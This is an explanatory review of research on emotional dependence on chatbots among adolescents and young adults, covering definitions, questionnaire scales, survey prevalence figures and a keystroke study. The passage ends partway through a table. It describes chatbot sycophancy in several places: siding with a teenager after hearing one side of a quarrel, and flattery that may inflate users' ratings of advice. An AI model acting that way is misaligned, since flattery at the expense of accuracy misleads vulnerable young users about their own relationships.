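# Emotional dependence on chatbots among young users: long personal conversations, engagement and harm

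## What counts as emotional dependence on a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum built the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. It mostly rephrased what people typed, yet users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it, as Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) recount in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can converse for hours on nearly any subject. Adolescents (about 10 to 17) and young adults (about 18 to 25) use them for schoolwork, and some also talk to them about self-esteem, friendships, romance and distress. Some come to need these conversations to cope with their feelings. Psychologists and psychiatrists call this emotional dependence, among other names, and disagree about where it starts, how to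 measure it and whether it can amount to an addiction.

In an invented but ordinary case, 15-year-old Hanna opens ChatGPT for help with an essay on *Macbeth*. After ten minutes she has a plan. Then she types that her best friend has stopped sitting with her at lunch. The chatbot asks what happened, and an hour later she is still writing about the quarrel.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI sells for many tasks, and people also use it for personal talk. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot built for friendship, romance or role-play (acting out a story in turns with the chatbot). *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinction and separates the evidence on "assistant-first" and "companion-first" systems. The distinction is between products, but a single conversation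 can include both kinds of use, as Hanna's did in the window where she was planning her essay.

Each message in that window, whether hers or the chatbot's, is one turn, and the unbroken stretch of conversation is one session. Studies end a session at different points, so their counts of turns per session may not match.

By Wednesday the product has saved some of what Hanna wrote, so the chatbot can bring up the friend by name when Hanna comes back. In 2025, Smith and colleagues judged this kind of memory still poor and described Replika users who had to keep reminding the chatbot of their own names and interests. In 2026, Li and colleagues listed continuity across sessions as a recurring feature of companion products.

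The chatbot has also told Hanna that her friend is being unfair, though it has heard only Hanna's side of the quarrel. That may be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Li and colleagues link sycophancy to a common training method that uses people's ratings of replies to steer the model. The method makes replies more supportive and deferential, and it can make them too agreeable in ambiguous situations such as this quarrel.

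### From habit to addiction

Nothing that Hanna did on Tuesday amounts to dependence. If she now comes back every evening, a log of her messages or minutes would show frequent use, but not what the conversations are for. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the point that, among older people, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing feelings.

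Hours of use are also a poor guide to dependence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a psychiatric review (Vasiliu, 2026), describes a 50-year-old man who role-played with five virtual lovers on ChatGPT for about two hours a day, and whose infatuation was disturbing his sleep and work. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,081 Chinese college students aged 17 to 26. More than half spent over two hours a day with conversational AI, for purposes including daily communication, translation and coursework, and that much use isn't enough on its own to call them ill.

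Attachment is a felt bond, and in everyday speech Hanna is attached to the chatbot as soon as she is fond of it and looks forward to talking to it. Attachment theory has a stricter definition. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on a recent review, lists the four functions a bond must serve under the classic theory. Hanna would want to stay close to the chatbot, turn to it as a safe haven when upset, use it as a secure base that gives her the confidence to try things such as speaking to her friend, and be distressed if she were cut off from it. A child can be attached to a parent in all four ways and be well.

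Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot to manage feelings so much that its absence distresses the user or that she neglects other support. Hanna would show signs of it if a day's outage left her unable to settle, or if she no longer told her elder sister about the quarrels. Distress on separation is also part of attachment, so it isn't enough to identify dependence, and how she gets on without the chatbot matters too. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* similarly says that a meaningful bond can support a person's life, and that concern begins when the person repeatedly has difficulty adapting to changes in it, with consequences.

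Use is problematic when the person struggles to control it and it damages their sleep, school, work or relationships. A boy who means to stop at eleven but plays out pirate stories on a companion app until three, then sleeps through maths, week after week, has a problem whether or not he is attached to the characters. Conversely, Hanna could depend on her chatbot for comfort and still put the phone away at ten.

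Behavioural addiction is the most serious of these terms. Vasiliu defines it as a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal (feeling bad without it) and continued use despite bad consequences. One rough week of exams and late-night chats would not meet this definition. The diagnostic manuals DSM-5-TR (American) and ICD-11 (World Health Organization) have no entry for chatbots. DSM-5-TR recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder for further study, while ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders.

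Authors disagree most over the word "dependence". Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves it for cases of impaired control or harm to daily life. Vasiliu defines it as a psychological reliance that need not involve either, yet ranks it above problematic use in a pyramid of severity, which is hard to reconcile with his definition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed adolescents for *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, use it to mean emotional reliance on AI, which they explicitly distinguish from addiction and problematic use. Hanna on the day of the outage would count as dependent under Yang and colleagues' definition, but under Yan's only if she had also lost control of her use or come to some harm.

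### What the questionnaires ask

Almost all research on the subject relies on questionnaires. Respondents rate how far they agree with a set of statements, and researchers add up or average the ratings. One such scale, the AIDep-22, appears in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*. It has 22 statements rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so totals run from 22 to 110. Its emotional part includes "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI", and its loss-of-control part includes a statement about having tried to cut down and "never succeeded for long". The remaining statements are about handing academic tasks to the AI or asking it for answers before thinking for oneself.

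The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is shorter. It has eight statements, such as "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or ...", each answered from 1 to 7, so totals range from 8 to 56. According to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, the scale has no clinical cut-off at which dependence begins, and a score only places a person higher or lower than others.

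*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that scales based on the symptoms of addiction may confound emotional dependence with functional dependence, in which a person needs the tool to get work done. For example, a student with a deadline in an hour could agree with both statements about feeling uneasy or anxious without AI, even if they have never told a chatbot a secret.

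A contented frequent user can also score high. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, analysed a scale from a study of ChatGPT in learning and quoted six of its statements. Suppose two pupils rate these statements from 1 to 5. The first talks with ChatGPT a great deal and enjoys it. She marks 5 for "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" and always preferring it as a source of information, and 1 for the rest. The second pupil uses it less and resents it. He marks 5 for using it "involuntarily", finding it difficult to stop and feeling uncomfortable without it, and 1 for the rest. Both score 18 out of 30, although only the second has reported any loss of control.

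The scale that Chen and colleagues developed has 20 statements, each answered from 1 to 6, in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification (feeling better through use) and negative impact. Among 687 students aged 17 to 28, the average for uncontrollability was 4.26, well above the midpoint of 3.5. This group also covers frequent use, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a student has lost control. In another sample, of 892 students aged 17 to 25, uncontrollability and mood modification had no reliable link with wellbeing (correlations of 0.06 and 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Withdrawal and negative impact were weakly linked to lower wellbeing (−0.11 and −0.15). So a student can score high on uncontrollability and mood modification and be as satisfied with life as students who score low.

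That does not rule out harm. In the same sample, uncontrollability and mood modification correlated with more depression (0.25 and 0.27), and negative impact did so much more strongly (0.54). The most striking correlation, 0.78 between negative impact and difficulties in friendships, calls for some caution. The negative impact statements already cover conflict in real-life relationships caused by AI use, so the two scores partly measure the same thing.

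The scale also measures little about closeness. Its first draft had 51 statements in eight groups, including virtual intimacy, but no group of that name remained after the statistical sorting. Yan finds it strong on impairment and weaker on relationships. Attachment scales have the opposite gap. *Beyond Overlap* used a seven-statement version of the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, with answers from 1 to 7. That scale includes "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." A high score on it is evidence of a bond, but it doesn't measure effects on sleep, school or the ability to stop.

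Most of these scales come from work with students and other adults. Yang and colleagues made one for adolescents and gave it to 1,589 Chinese pupils with a mean age of 14.6. They took the "craving" part of a questionnaire about dependence in close human relationships, replaced the partner with AI and first tried out the wording on teenagers. Scores on the resulting five statements were only weakly related to scores for addiction to short videos (0.22), so the scale does not just identify pupils who overuse screens in general. But the researchers did not measure how long the pupils used AI each day or test the scale against problematic AI use or impairment. It is unknown whether the scale can tell a dependent user from a fond, regular one, which is the distinction that matters for Hanna's age group.

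### The dispute over attachment and addiction

The review that Dolan reports appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led the team, which reviewed 12 studies from 2010 to 2025. They distinguished between physical robots, scripted chatbots and generative chatbots, and examined what each study had measured. The studies found that people formed bonds that mattered to them, but did not show attachment in the strict sense or a behavioural addiction distinct from those already known.

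Their case rests on definitions. Enjoying a chatbot's company, or sensing that someone is there, does not establish the four functions of attachment. Relying on it for reassurance is a disorder only if the person loses control over it, neglects the rest of life for it or continues despite harm. In one of the 12 studies, 90 per cent of student Replika users reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures don't show whether Replika served anyone as a secure base or whether anyone had trouble stopping.

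The verdict rests on only twelve studies. The authors do not claim to have found every relevant study, and they had to reconstruct their selection because the logs of the first search had not survived. Attachment could also exist even though these studies did not show it.

Other researchers think the bonds are attachments, and unusually strong ones. A summary by D3, a research institute at Harvard, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". According to the summary, people already become attached to pets, celebrities and even things, and a companion chatbot adds instant replies, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. In one study it cites, Replika users rated their relationship with their AI companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, so findings on Replika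 may not apply to Hanna's evenings with ChatGPT.

Reactions to loss are better evidence than ratings of closeness, since distress at separation is one of the four functions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes interviews over time with 25 Replika users in Norway, aged 22 and over. Updates and technical faults set off grief at the loss of the bond. However, these users were adults who had chosen a companion app, and their grief is evidence of only one function. The secure base is harder to demonstrate because it requires evidence that the chatbot helps people go out into the world, and the usual worry is that chatbots discourage this.

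Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that a behavioural addiction framework can accommodate intensive chatbot use. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on research by the doctoral student Karen Shen and her colleagues, who describe addictive patterns that affect people's daily lives and suspect that chatbot design is partly to blame. The case for calling this use an addiction rests mostly on similarities to other addictions. Some users say that they have tried to stop and failed. Chatbots reply at once and tailor their replies to the person, so each reply can reward the user for sending a message. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with anger, distress and a sense of loss, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. He also expects that the concept of chatbot addiction may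 mature as the concepts of other behavioural addictions did before diagnostic manuals included them. The comparison with withdrawal is the weakest of these reasons, because people also grieve when a dog dies without having been addicted to it.

Gaming provides the usual template. *Prevalence, correlates, and comorbidities of internet gaming disorder and problematic game use*, a Korean national survey, sets out the nine criteria of the DSM-5:

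- preoccupation
- withdrawal
- tolerance
- failed attempts at control
- loss of other interests
- continued excessive use despite psychosocial problems
- deception about gaming
- escape
- functional impairment

A person who answers "yes" to five questions about the past year is classed as having the disorder. If the questions were about chatbots instead of games, a contented Hanna might answer yes to two, on preoccupation and escape, since she thinks about the conversations at school and has them to get over a bad day. The threshold would keep her from being classed as having the disorder, but only if the researcher applies it instead of adding up degrees of agreement.

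Vasiliu also argues that the method is circular. If researchers base their statements on the criteria for an existing addiction, they assume an addiction from the start, and people who agree with the statements will look addicted. This is a good objection, and the borrowing is widespread. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* took eight statements from a smartphone addiction scale, including "I rely too much on AI", which requires respondents to diagnose themselves. One study that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed took seven statements from a fast food addiction scale.

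Dagnino and colleagues' review covers 37 studies of "problematic AI use", 17 of them from China and 20 with college or university students. Two papers from the same year contradict each other on whether dependence is an addiction. One says researchers now recognise AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, and the other says dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A more serious problem is the mismatch between what studies set out to measure and what they asked. Dagnino and colleagues reread the statements in each questionnaire and sorted them by content. Six studies had framed their subject as psychological or emotional dependence, but only one of them used statements that mainly measured it. Four mainly measured addiction or compulsive use, and one was mixed or unclear.

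One of those four is the largest study in the whole review, with 3,843 Chinese adolescents, and its statements came from a smartphone addiction scale. Vasiliu reports that it found 17.14 per cent of the pupils dependent on AI at first and 24.19 per cent a semester later. The rise may well be real, but it is a rise in agreement with statements about compulsive use, so the figures cannot show how many teenagers rely on a chatbot for comfort.

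The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about terminology. These questionnaires cannot establish "addiction", or "attachment" in its technical sense. But settling the terminology does little for a teenager who cannot stop using a chatbot. Vasiliu offers a provisional list of signs for recognising such a person: loss of control; damage to school, work or social life; reliance on the chatbot to regulate mood; and continued use despite knowing the harm. A parent or doctor could look for all four without deciding whether to call the problem a disease.

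### What each kind of study can show

However good the scale, whether researchers can tell if a chatbot caused the trouble depends on the study's design. A cross-sectional study measures people once, so it can show that two things go together but not which came first. Yang and colleagues found higher dependence scores among adolescents who reported more emotional abuse (a correlation of 0.21), and they warn against inferring cause from this. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so it can show which change came first. The study of 3,843 adolescents linked anxiety and depression to later AI dependence and found no link in the other direction, though something else, such as trouble at home, might still have caused both. A randomised study assigns people by chance to different chatbots or ways of using them, as one four-week trial did with adults, so a later difference between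 the groups most likely comes from the assignment.

Most of the research consists of cross-sectional surveys. Yan graded 22 empirical studies by how well each could support claims about direction or cause, and placed 16 in the lower grade, six in the moderate grade and none in the highest. Student samples were especially common, and Yan lists adolescents among the groups that still need direct study.

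## Which young people talk to chatbots about themselves and their relationships?

Recent American surveys have found that between 12 per cent and nearly 60 per cent of young people turn to AI with their feelings. The figures differ mostly because the surveys ask different questions. The lowest comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, which asked about emotional support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), by the policy research institute RAND, asked about seeking advice when in a bad mood. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, covers children as young as nine. The highest figure is a preliminary one from The Jed Foundation (2026), which works to prevent suicide among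 teenagers and young adults.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Ever using a chatbot to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | The same teenagers | September–October 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for "casual conversation" | 16% |
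| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Using a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | March 2026 | Ever using AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% of AI users |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 American middle and high school pupils | October 2025–April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

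Hanna might answer no to Pew's question about support, because she opened ChatGPT for an essay and only drifted from *Macbeth* to the quarrel with her friend. She would probably answer yes to Common Sense Media, because she did discuss a personal problem. She would count in the Jed Foundation's figure, but so might a boy who was stressed about a chemistry test and asked a chatbot to explain the chemistry without mentioning the stress. The foundation's narrower questions gave lower figures. Nearly a third of pupils had used AI for relationship or problem-solving advice, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. The pupils came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's own programmes, so they do not represent the country.

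The percentages also have different bases. Common Sense Media's 37 per cent is a share of the children who use AI. Since 86 per cent of the sample use it, the figure for all children is about 32 per cent. Pew's 12 per cent is a share of all teenagers, and the figure for those who use chatbots is 18 per cent. Common Sense Media also defined AI broadly enough to include search summaries and writing assistants, so a child who typed a worry into Google and read the summary could have answered yes.

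Most of this use is occasional. Among the AI users in the Common Sense survey, 5 per cent discussed feelings or problems with AI daily, 8 per cent weekly, 10 per cent monthly and 14 per cent less often. When asked where they would go first with such a problem, 56 per cent of all the children surveyed chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent a chatbot.

### Is the number rising?

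RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) presents its 19.2 per cent as a rise of more than 40 per cent in a year, from 13.1 per cent. The earlier figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,058 people of the same ages in February and March 2025, so the gap was closer to nine months. Some of the rise may come from differences between the surveys. They used different panels, and the earlier one asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, while the later one added "stressed", which is likely to catch more people.

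More young people had sought such advice by the second survey, but the share of all respondents who did so at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6 per cent in early 2025 to 8.2 per cent in November. Among those who sought advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5 per cent to 42.8 per cent. Only ten of the 1,058 people in the first survey sought advice daily or almost daily.

Of the users in November, 91.7 per cent called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND's researchers note that chatbots' flattery may explain part of that. Most (63.3 per cent) had told no one that they used a chatbot this way. Parents would be unlikely to guess, since in Pew's survey 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots but only 51 per cent of parents thought their teenager did. Only 18 per cent of parents were comfortable with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot.

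Secrecy is also a problem for the surveys. Pew reached its teenagers through their parents, and 449 eligible parents did not give permission to contact the child. The response rate was 1.2 per cent, counting every stage from joining the panel to finishing the questionnaire. Weighting can match such a sample to the population on race or household income, but it cannot correct for an unwillingness to talk about private matters.

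### Where the 72 per cent came from

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and over half at least a few times a month. These figures may cover more than apps such as Replika and Character.AI, because the survey of 1,060 teenagers, from April and May 2025, defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this could include ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way.

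Respondents had to decide for themselves whether ChatGPT was a "digital friend" that they could text whenever they wanted. People can text any chatbot on a phone whenever they want. Pew's survey a few months later found that only 64 per cent of teenagers of the same ages used chatbots of any kind, so the 72 per cent is best read as a rough count of teenagers who had tried a chatbot. The more informative number is the roughly one in three who had used a companion for social interaction and relationships, which covered role-play, romance, friendship, emotional support and conversation practice.

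Records from children's devices give a much lower figure for dedicated companion apps. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor a child's phone or tablet. The data covered 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Seventeen AI apps had ten or more users, and seven of these are marketed for companionship. Of the seven, PolyBuzz (172 users) and Character.AI (128) had far more users than the others. At most 6.5 per cent of the sample used any of the seven, assuming no child used more than one. ChatGPT had 1,632 users, or 25.2 per cent of the sample.

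The same records show that most children spent little time on AI apps. Of those aged 15 to 17, 50.4 per cent had used one, as had 42.0 per cent of those aged 13 and 14. Among users of all ages, the median use was 0.18 minutes a day, about eleven seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes because a few children used the apps far more, the heaviest user averaging nearly three hours a day. A survey that records only whether someone has ever used a chatbot would put the heaviest user and the median user in the same group.

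These figures are probably underestimates. The monitoring missed chatbots opened in a web browser and messages spoken aloud, and it relied mainly on active typing, so it may have missed time spent reading replies. Families who pay for a monitoring app may also supervise their children more closely than others. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, which sells the app. The time a child spends in an app also doesn't show what the child talked about. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, examined keystrokes to find out.

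### What a yes can hide

*Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt of 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. The survey asked whether students had held "friend-like" conversations with a chatbot in the past month, and 234 (14.6 per cent) said yes. The researchers then read the students' own descriptions of these conversations and found that most were about practical matters such as schoolwork. Only 39 students, 2.4 per cent of the sample, had used a chatbot for casual company or emotional support.

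That is one in six of those who had said yes. Shrinking the American figures by the same factor would be wrong, because the questions differ and the Danish results date from January 2025 or earlier, when chatbots were less capable and less widely used. Herbener also warns that students with a particular interest in chatbots may have been more likely to take part. Still, none of the American surveys above describes a similar check on what its respondents had in mind. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* likewise found that about three-quarters of pupils had used generative AI but few had used it socially.

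Other questions inflate the count more obviously, because they also ask about people the respondent knows. WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* reports a survey of 1,000 American high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. Forty-two per cent said that they "or someone they know" had used AI for companionship, and nearly one in five said that they or someone they know had had a romantic relationship with AI. If one student in a class of 25 tells the others about such a relationship, all 25 can truthfully answer yes.

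### Age, sex and race

Personal use becomes more common with age. In the Common Sense survey, 29 per cent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. RAND's researchers found that people aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of those aged 12 to 14 of having sought mental health advice from a chatbot, with a plausible range of 1.98 to 6.74. (Odds are the number who did something divided by the number who did not.) The Jed Foundation reports that middle school pupils were more likely than high school pupils to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, but the schools it surveyed and the question it asked were unusual, so the other two surveys are the better guide.

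Results for girls and boys conflict. RAND found the odds were about twice as high for females as for males (odds ratio 2.10), whereas Pew found that boys and girls used chatbots for broadly the same tasks. In Pew's survey, 21 per cent of Black teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13 per cent of Hispanic and 8 per cent of White teenagers. The margin of error for Black teenagers was 7.8 percentage points, so the gap with White teenagers is real but its size is uncertain. RAND's first survey, which had only 103 Black respondents, found no reliable difference.

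### Self-esteem

The most detailed evidence on who confides in chatbots comes from Czech schools. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) reports a survey of 42,772 pupils aged 13 to 17, who completed it online in class, supervised by a teacher. The pupils rated 18 statements about their worth at home, at school and among peers. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on three groups with high (31 per cent of pupils), moderate (39 per cent) and low (30 per cent) self-esteem.

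Pupils in the low group scored lower than those in the high group in all three settings. The method could have found pupils who felt valued at home but worthless among classmates, but it found none. The widest gap was at home, where the median was 3.83 out of 4 in the high group and 2.50 in the low group. Among peers the medians were 2.83 and 2.33, though the peer questions were the least reliable part of the scale and may have hidden a larger difference.

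On every question about AI, pupils with low self-esteem were the most likely to say yes:

| What pupils reported | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot as a friend, sometimes or regularly | 25% | 43% | 2.24 |
| Talking to AI about relationships and feelings | 11% | 22% | 2.29 |
| Telling AI something they would be ashamed to tell others | 8% | 20% | 2.96 |
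| Finding it easier to confide in AI than in a real person | 7% | 20% | 3.31 |
| AI helping when they felt lonely or sad | 6% | 17% | 3.08 |

Among pupils with low self-esteem, 43 per cent had talked to a chatbot as a friend, compared with 25 per cent of the most confident pupils. That makes them 1.7 times as likely to do it. The odds ratio of 2.24 makes the difference look bigger because the behaviour is common. The three largest odds ratios in the table are for finding AI easier to confide in, turning to it for comfort when lonely or sad, and telling it something shameful. Low self-esteem therefore seems to be more strongly linked to taking troubles and secrets to a chatbot than to chatting with one.

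The three groups are only roughly separated. They scored 0.51 on a measure of how cleanly the method separates people, where 1 is perfect, so many pupils could as easily have been placed in another group. The researchers also reduced every answer about AI to yes or no, so a pupil who confided in AI once counts the same as one who does so every night. Pupils answered with a teacher in the room, so some may not have admitted to confiding in AI at all.

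### Loneliness and distress

In a Canadian study, pupils who used AI for emotional support were more likely to be distressed. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues analysed answers given between May 2025 and March 2026 by 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) at four Ontario school boards. About 21 per cent had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for relationship advice. Of these, 57.7 per cent scored above the threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 per cent of the other pupils.

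Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that this makes them 1.98 times as likely to be above the threshold, with a plausible range of 1.91 to 2.04. The difference shrinks to 26 per cent when the researchers compare pupils with similar demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and sense of mattering to others, so most of the raw difference overlaps with these factors. Pupils who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems, which suggests that part of the link has little to do with confiding in a chatbot.

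Most distressed pupils do not turn to chatbots. The Ontario percentages imply that about 14,000 pupils were above the threshold, and that only around a third of them had used AI for emotional support. Surgo Health's figure is lower, with 12 per cent of young people who reported mental health struggles using generative AI for support. Its research drew on more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, according to WCBM's *Youth and AI*. Chatbots do not simply replace professional care. In RAND's later survey, respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of also having asked a chatbot.

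Lonely young people are also more likely to talk to chatbots about personal matters. In the Common Sense survey, 45 per cent of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who hardly ever or never did. The share was 48 per cent among children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends and 31 per cent among those who did not find it hard at all. The 39 Danish students were lonelier, and felt less supported by others, than both students who did not use chatbots and those who used them for practical purposes. The group is small, but the result agrees with the larger surveys.

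The Jed Foundation found that pupils who used AI for emotional support, problem-solving advice or companionship, or when they were upset, had poorer mental health, were lonelier and had "a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors". The preliminary release gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large these differences are. Because the finding covers pupils' history, some of the suicidal thoughts and behaviors may date from before they first used a chatbot.

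### Would a month without AI be hard?

To look for signs of reliance, Common Sense Media also asked AI users how hard they would find it to give up AI for a month. Of the children who use AI daily, 42 per cent answered "very hard" or "somewhat hard", compared with 20 per cent of all AI users. Only 11 per cent of the daily users chose "very hard". Laura Zimmermann, who directs the organisation's research on young people and AI, presents the result as a sign of dependency in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*.

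A child who says a month without AI would be "very hard" may be emotionally dependent on it, but the question doesn't show what the child would miss. Among AI users aged 16 and 17, 30 per cent use AI for schoolwork every day, and for them a month without it would mean slower homework. The survey also counted the summaries that appear above search results as AI, and these are hard to avoid. The question therefore confuses functional with emotional dependence, as the longer questionnaires also do. It also relies on children's predictions of their own reactions, which may be wrong. An answer of "very hard" doesn't show that a child has tried and failed to stop, lost sleep or neglected friends.

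The survey also asked whether children agreed with the statement "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do." Of the children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, 25 per cent agreed, against 3 per cent of the AI users who had not. This suggests that these conversations matter a good deal to some children. But a child can feel understood by a chatbot without being emotionally dependent on it. Emotional dependence is defined by neglect of other support and distress at the chatbot's absence, and the statement measures neither.

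### Which came first?

All these surveys questioned each young person once. Suppose three pupils fill in the Ontario questionnaire on the same morning, and all three are lonely, distressed and regularly tell a chatbot about it. Hanna became lonely after the quarrel and then started talking to a chatbot. The second pupil started using a chatbot for fun and then stopped seeing his friends, which made him lonely. The third pupil's parents are separating, which made her both unhappy and keen to talk to something that would not take sides. Because their answers are identical, no analysis of that morning's data can distinguish the three cases.

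Statistical adjustment helps with the third pupil if the survey includes questions about her parents. It can mislead about the second pupil. If chatbot use made him lonely, comparing him only with equally lonely pupils removes part of the harm that the researchers are looking for. The 26 per cent that remains in the Ontario study could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of chatbots.

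More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 563 online chatbot users, not a sample of minors, and fitted a model in which low self-esteem leads to social anxiety and a wish to escape, which then lead to problematic use. The model draws on the theory of compensatory internet use, which holds that people use technology heavily to make up for what their lives lack. This account is plausible, and the Czech researchers favour it too. But Yao and colleagues measured everything at the same time and took the direction of cause and effect from the theory. The same correlations could appear if problematic chatbot use lowered people's self-esteem.

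Common Sense Media reports that 54 per cent of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who use it less than once a month or never. It says AI use may lead to loneliness, lonely children may use more AI, or something else may contribute to both. In Contemporary Pediatrics' *Anne Maheux, PhD, discusses trends in youth adoption of generative AI* (2026), Maheux calls for studies that follow the same young people over time and combine records of what they do with their own accounts of how they feel.

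## Are personal conversations really longer?

In a keystroke study, Maheux and colleagues analysed what 3,363 American minors typed into chatbot apps. The children typed more on days when they talked to a chatbot about their troubles than on days when they used it for homework, and they typed the most on days when they acted out stories. But the researchers measured typing per day rather than per conversation, and their way of sorting the days makes conversations about some topics look longer than they are. Nobody appears to have measured how long young people's conversations about self-esteem or relationships last.

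### What the children typed

All the children had the Aura monitoring app and used its optional keyboard, which records typing. From January to September 2025 the researchers collected text from 88 apps built mainly around generative AI, including ChatGPT, Character.AI and PolyBuzz. Like the team's study of time spent in AI apps, this one missed conversations by voice or in a web browser. It also left out the chatbots inside Snapchat and Meta's apps.

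The children were between 1 and 17 years old, according to the birth years their parents entered. Eight were listed as one-year-olds, so some parents probably mistyped the year or shared the device. Two-thirds of the data come from children aged 12 to 15, so the results describe that age group best.

The researchers grouped everything one child typed into one app on one day into a single unit, called a user-app-day (app-day for short), rather than dividing the text into sessions. If Hanna asks ChatGPT about *Macbeth* before school and about her friend at bedtime, she produces one app-day. The bedtime conversation is split between two app-days if she is still writing after midnight. The study covers 42,355 app-days.

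To sort the text, the team read samples, drew up eleven themes and wrote instructions for an OpenAI language model, which assigned themes to every app-day. Two people had sorted 360 app-days by hand as a benchmark. On the 40 that both of them read, they agreed 80 per cent of the time. Against the benchmark, the model scored 0.81 out of 1 on a scale that penalises both missed and false labels. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns, but the model still made a fair number of errors.

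The table shows nine of the themes, leaving out bare greetings and requests for sexual information or images. The last column is the number of app-days with a theme divided by the number of children who had at least one such app-day.

| Theme | Share of app-days | Share of children | App-days per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62.2% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15.3% | 20.9% | 9.2 |
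| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% | 11.8 |
| General role-play | 8.8% | 18.5% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% | 7.1 |
| Talking as to a friend | 6.2% | 25.3% | 3.1 |
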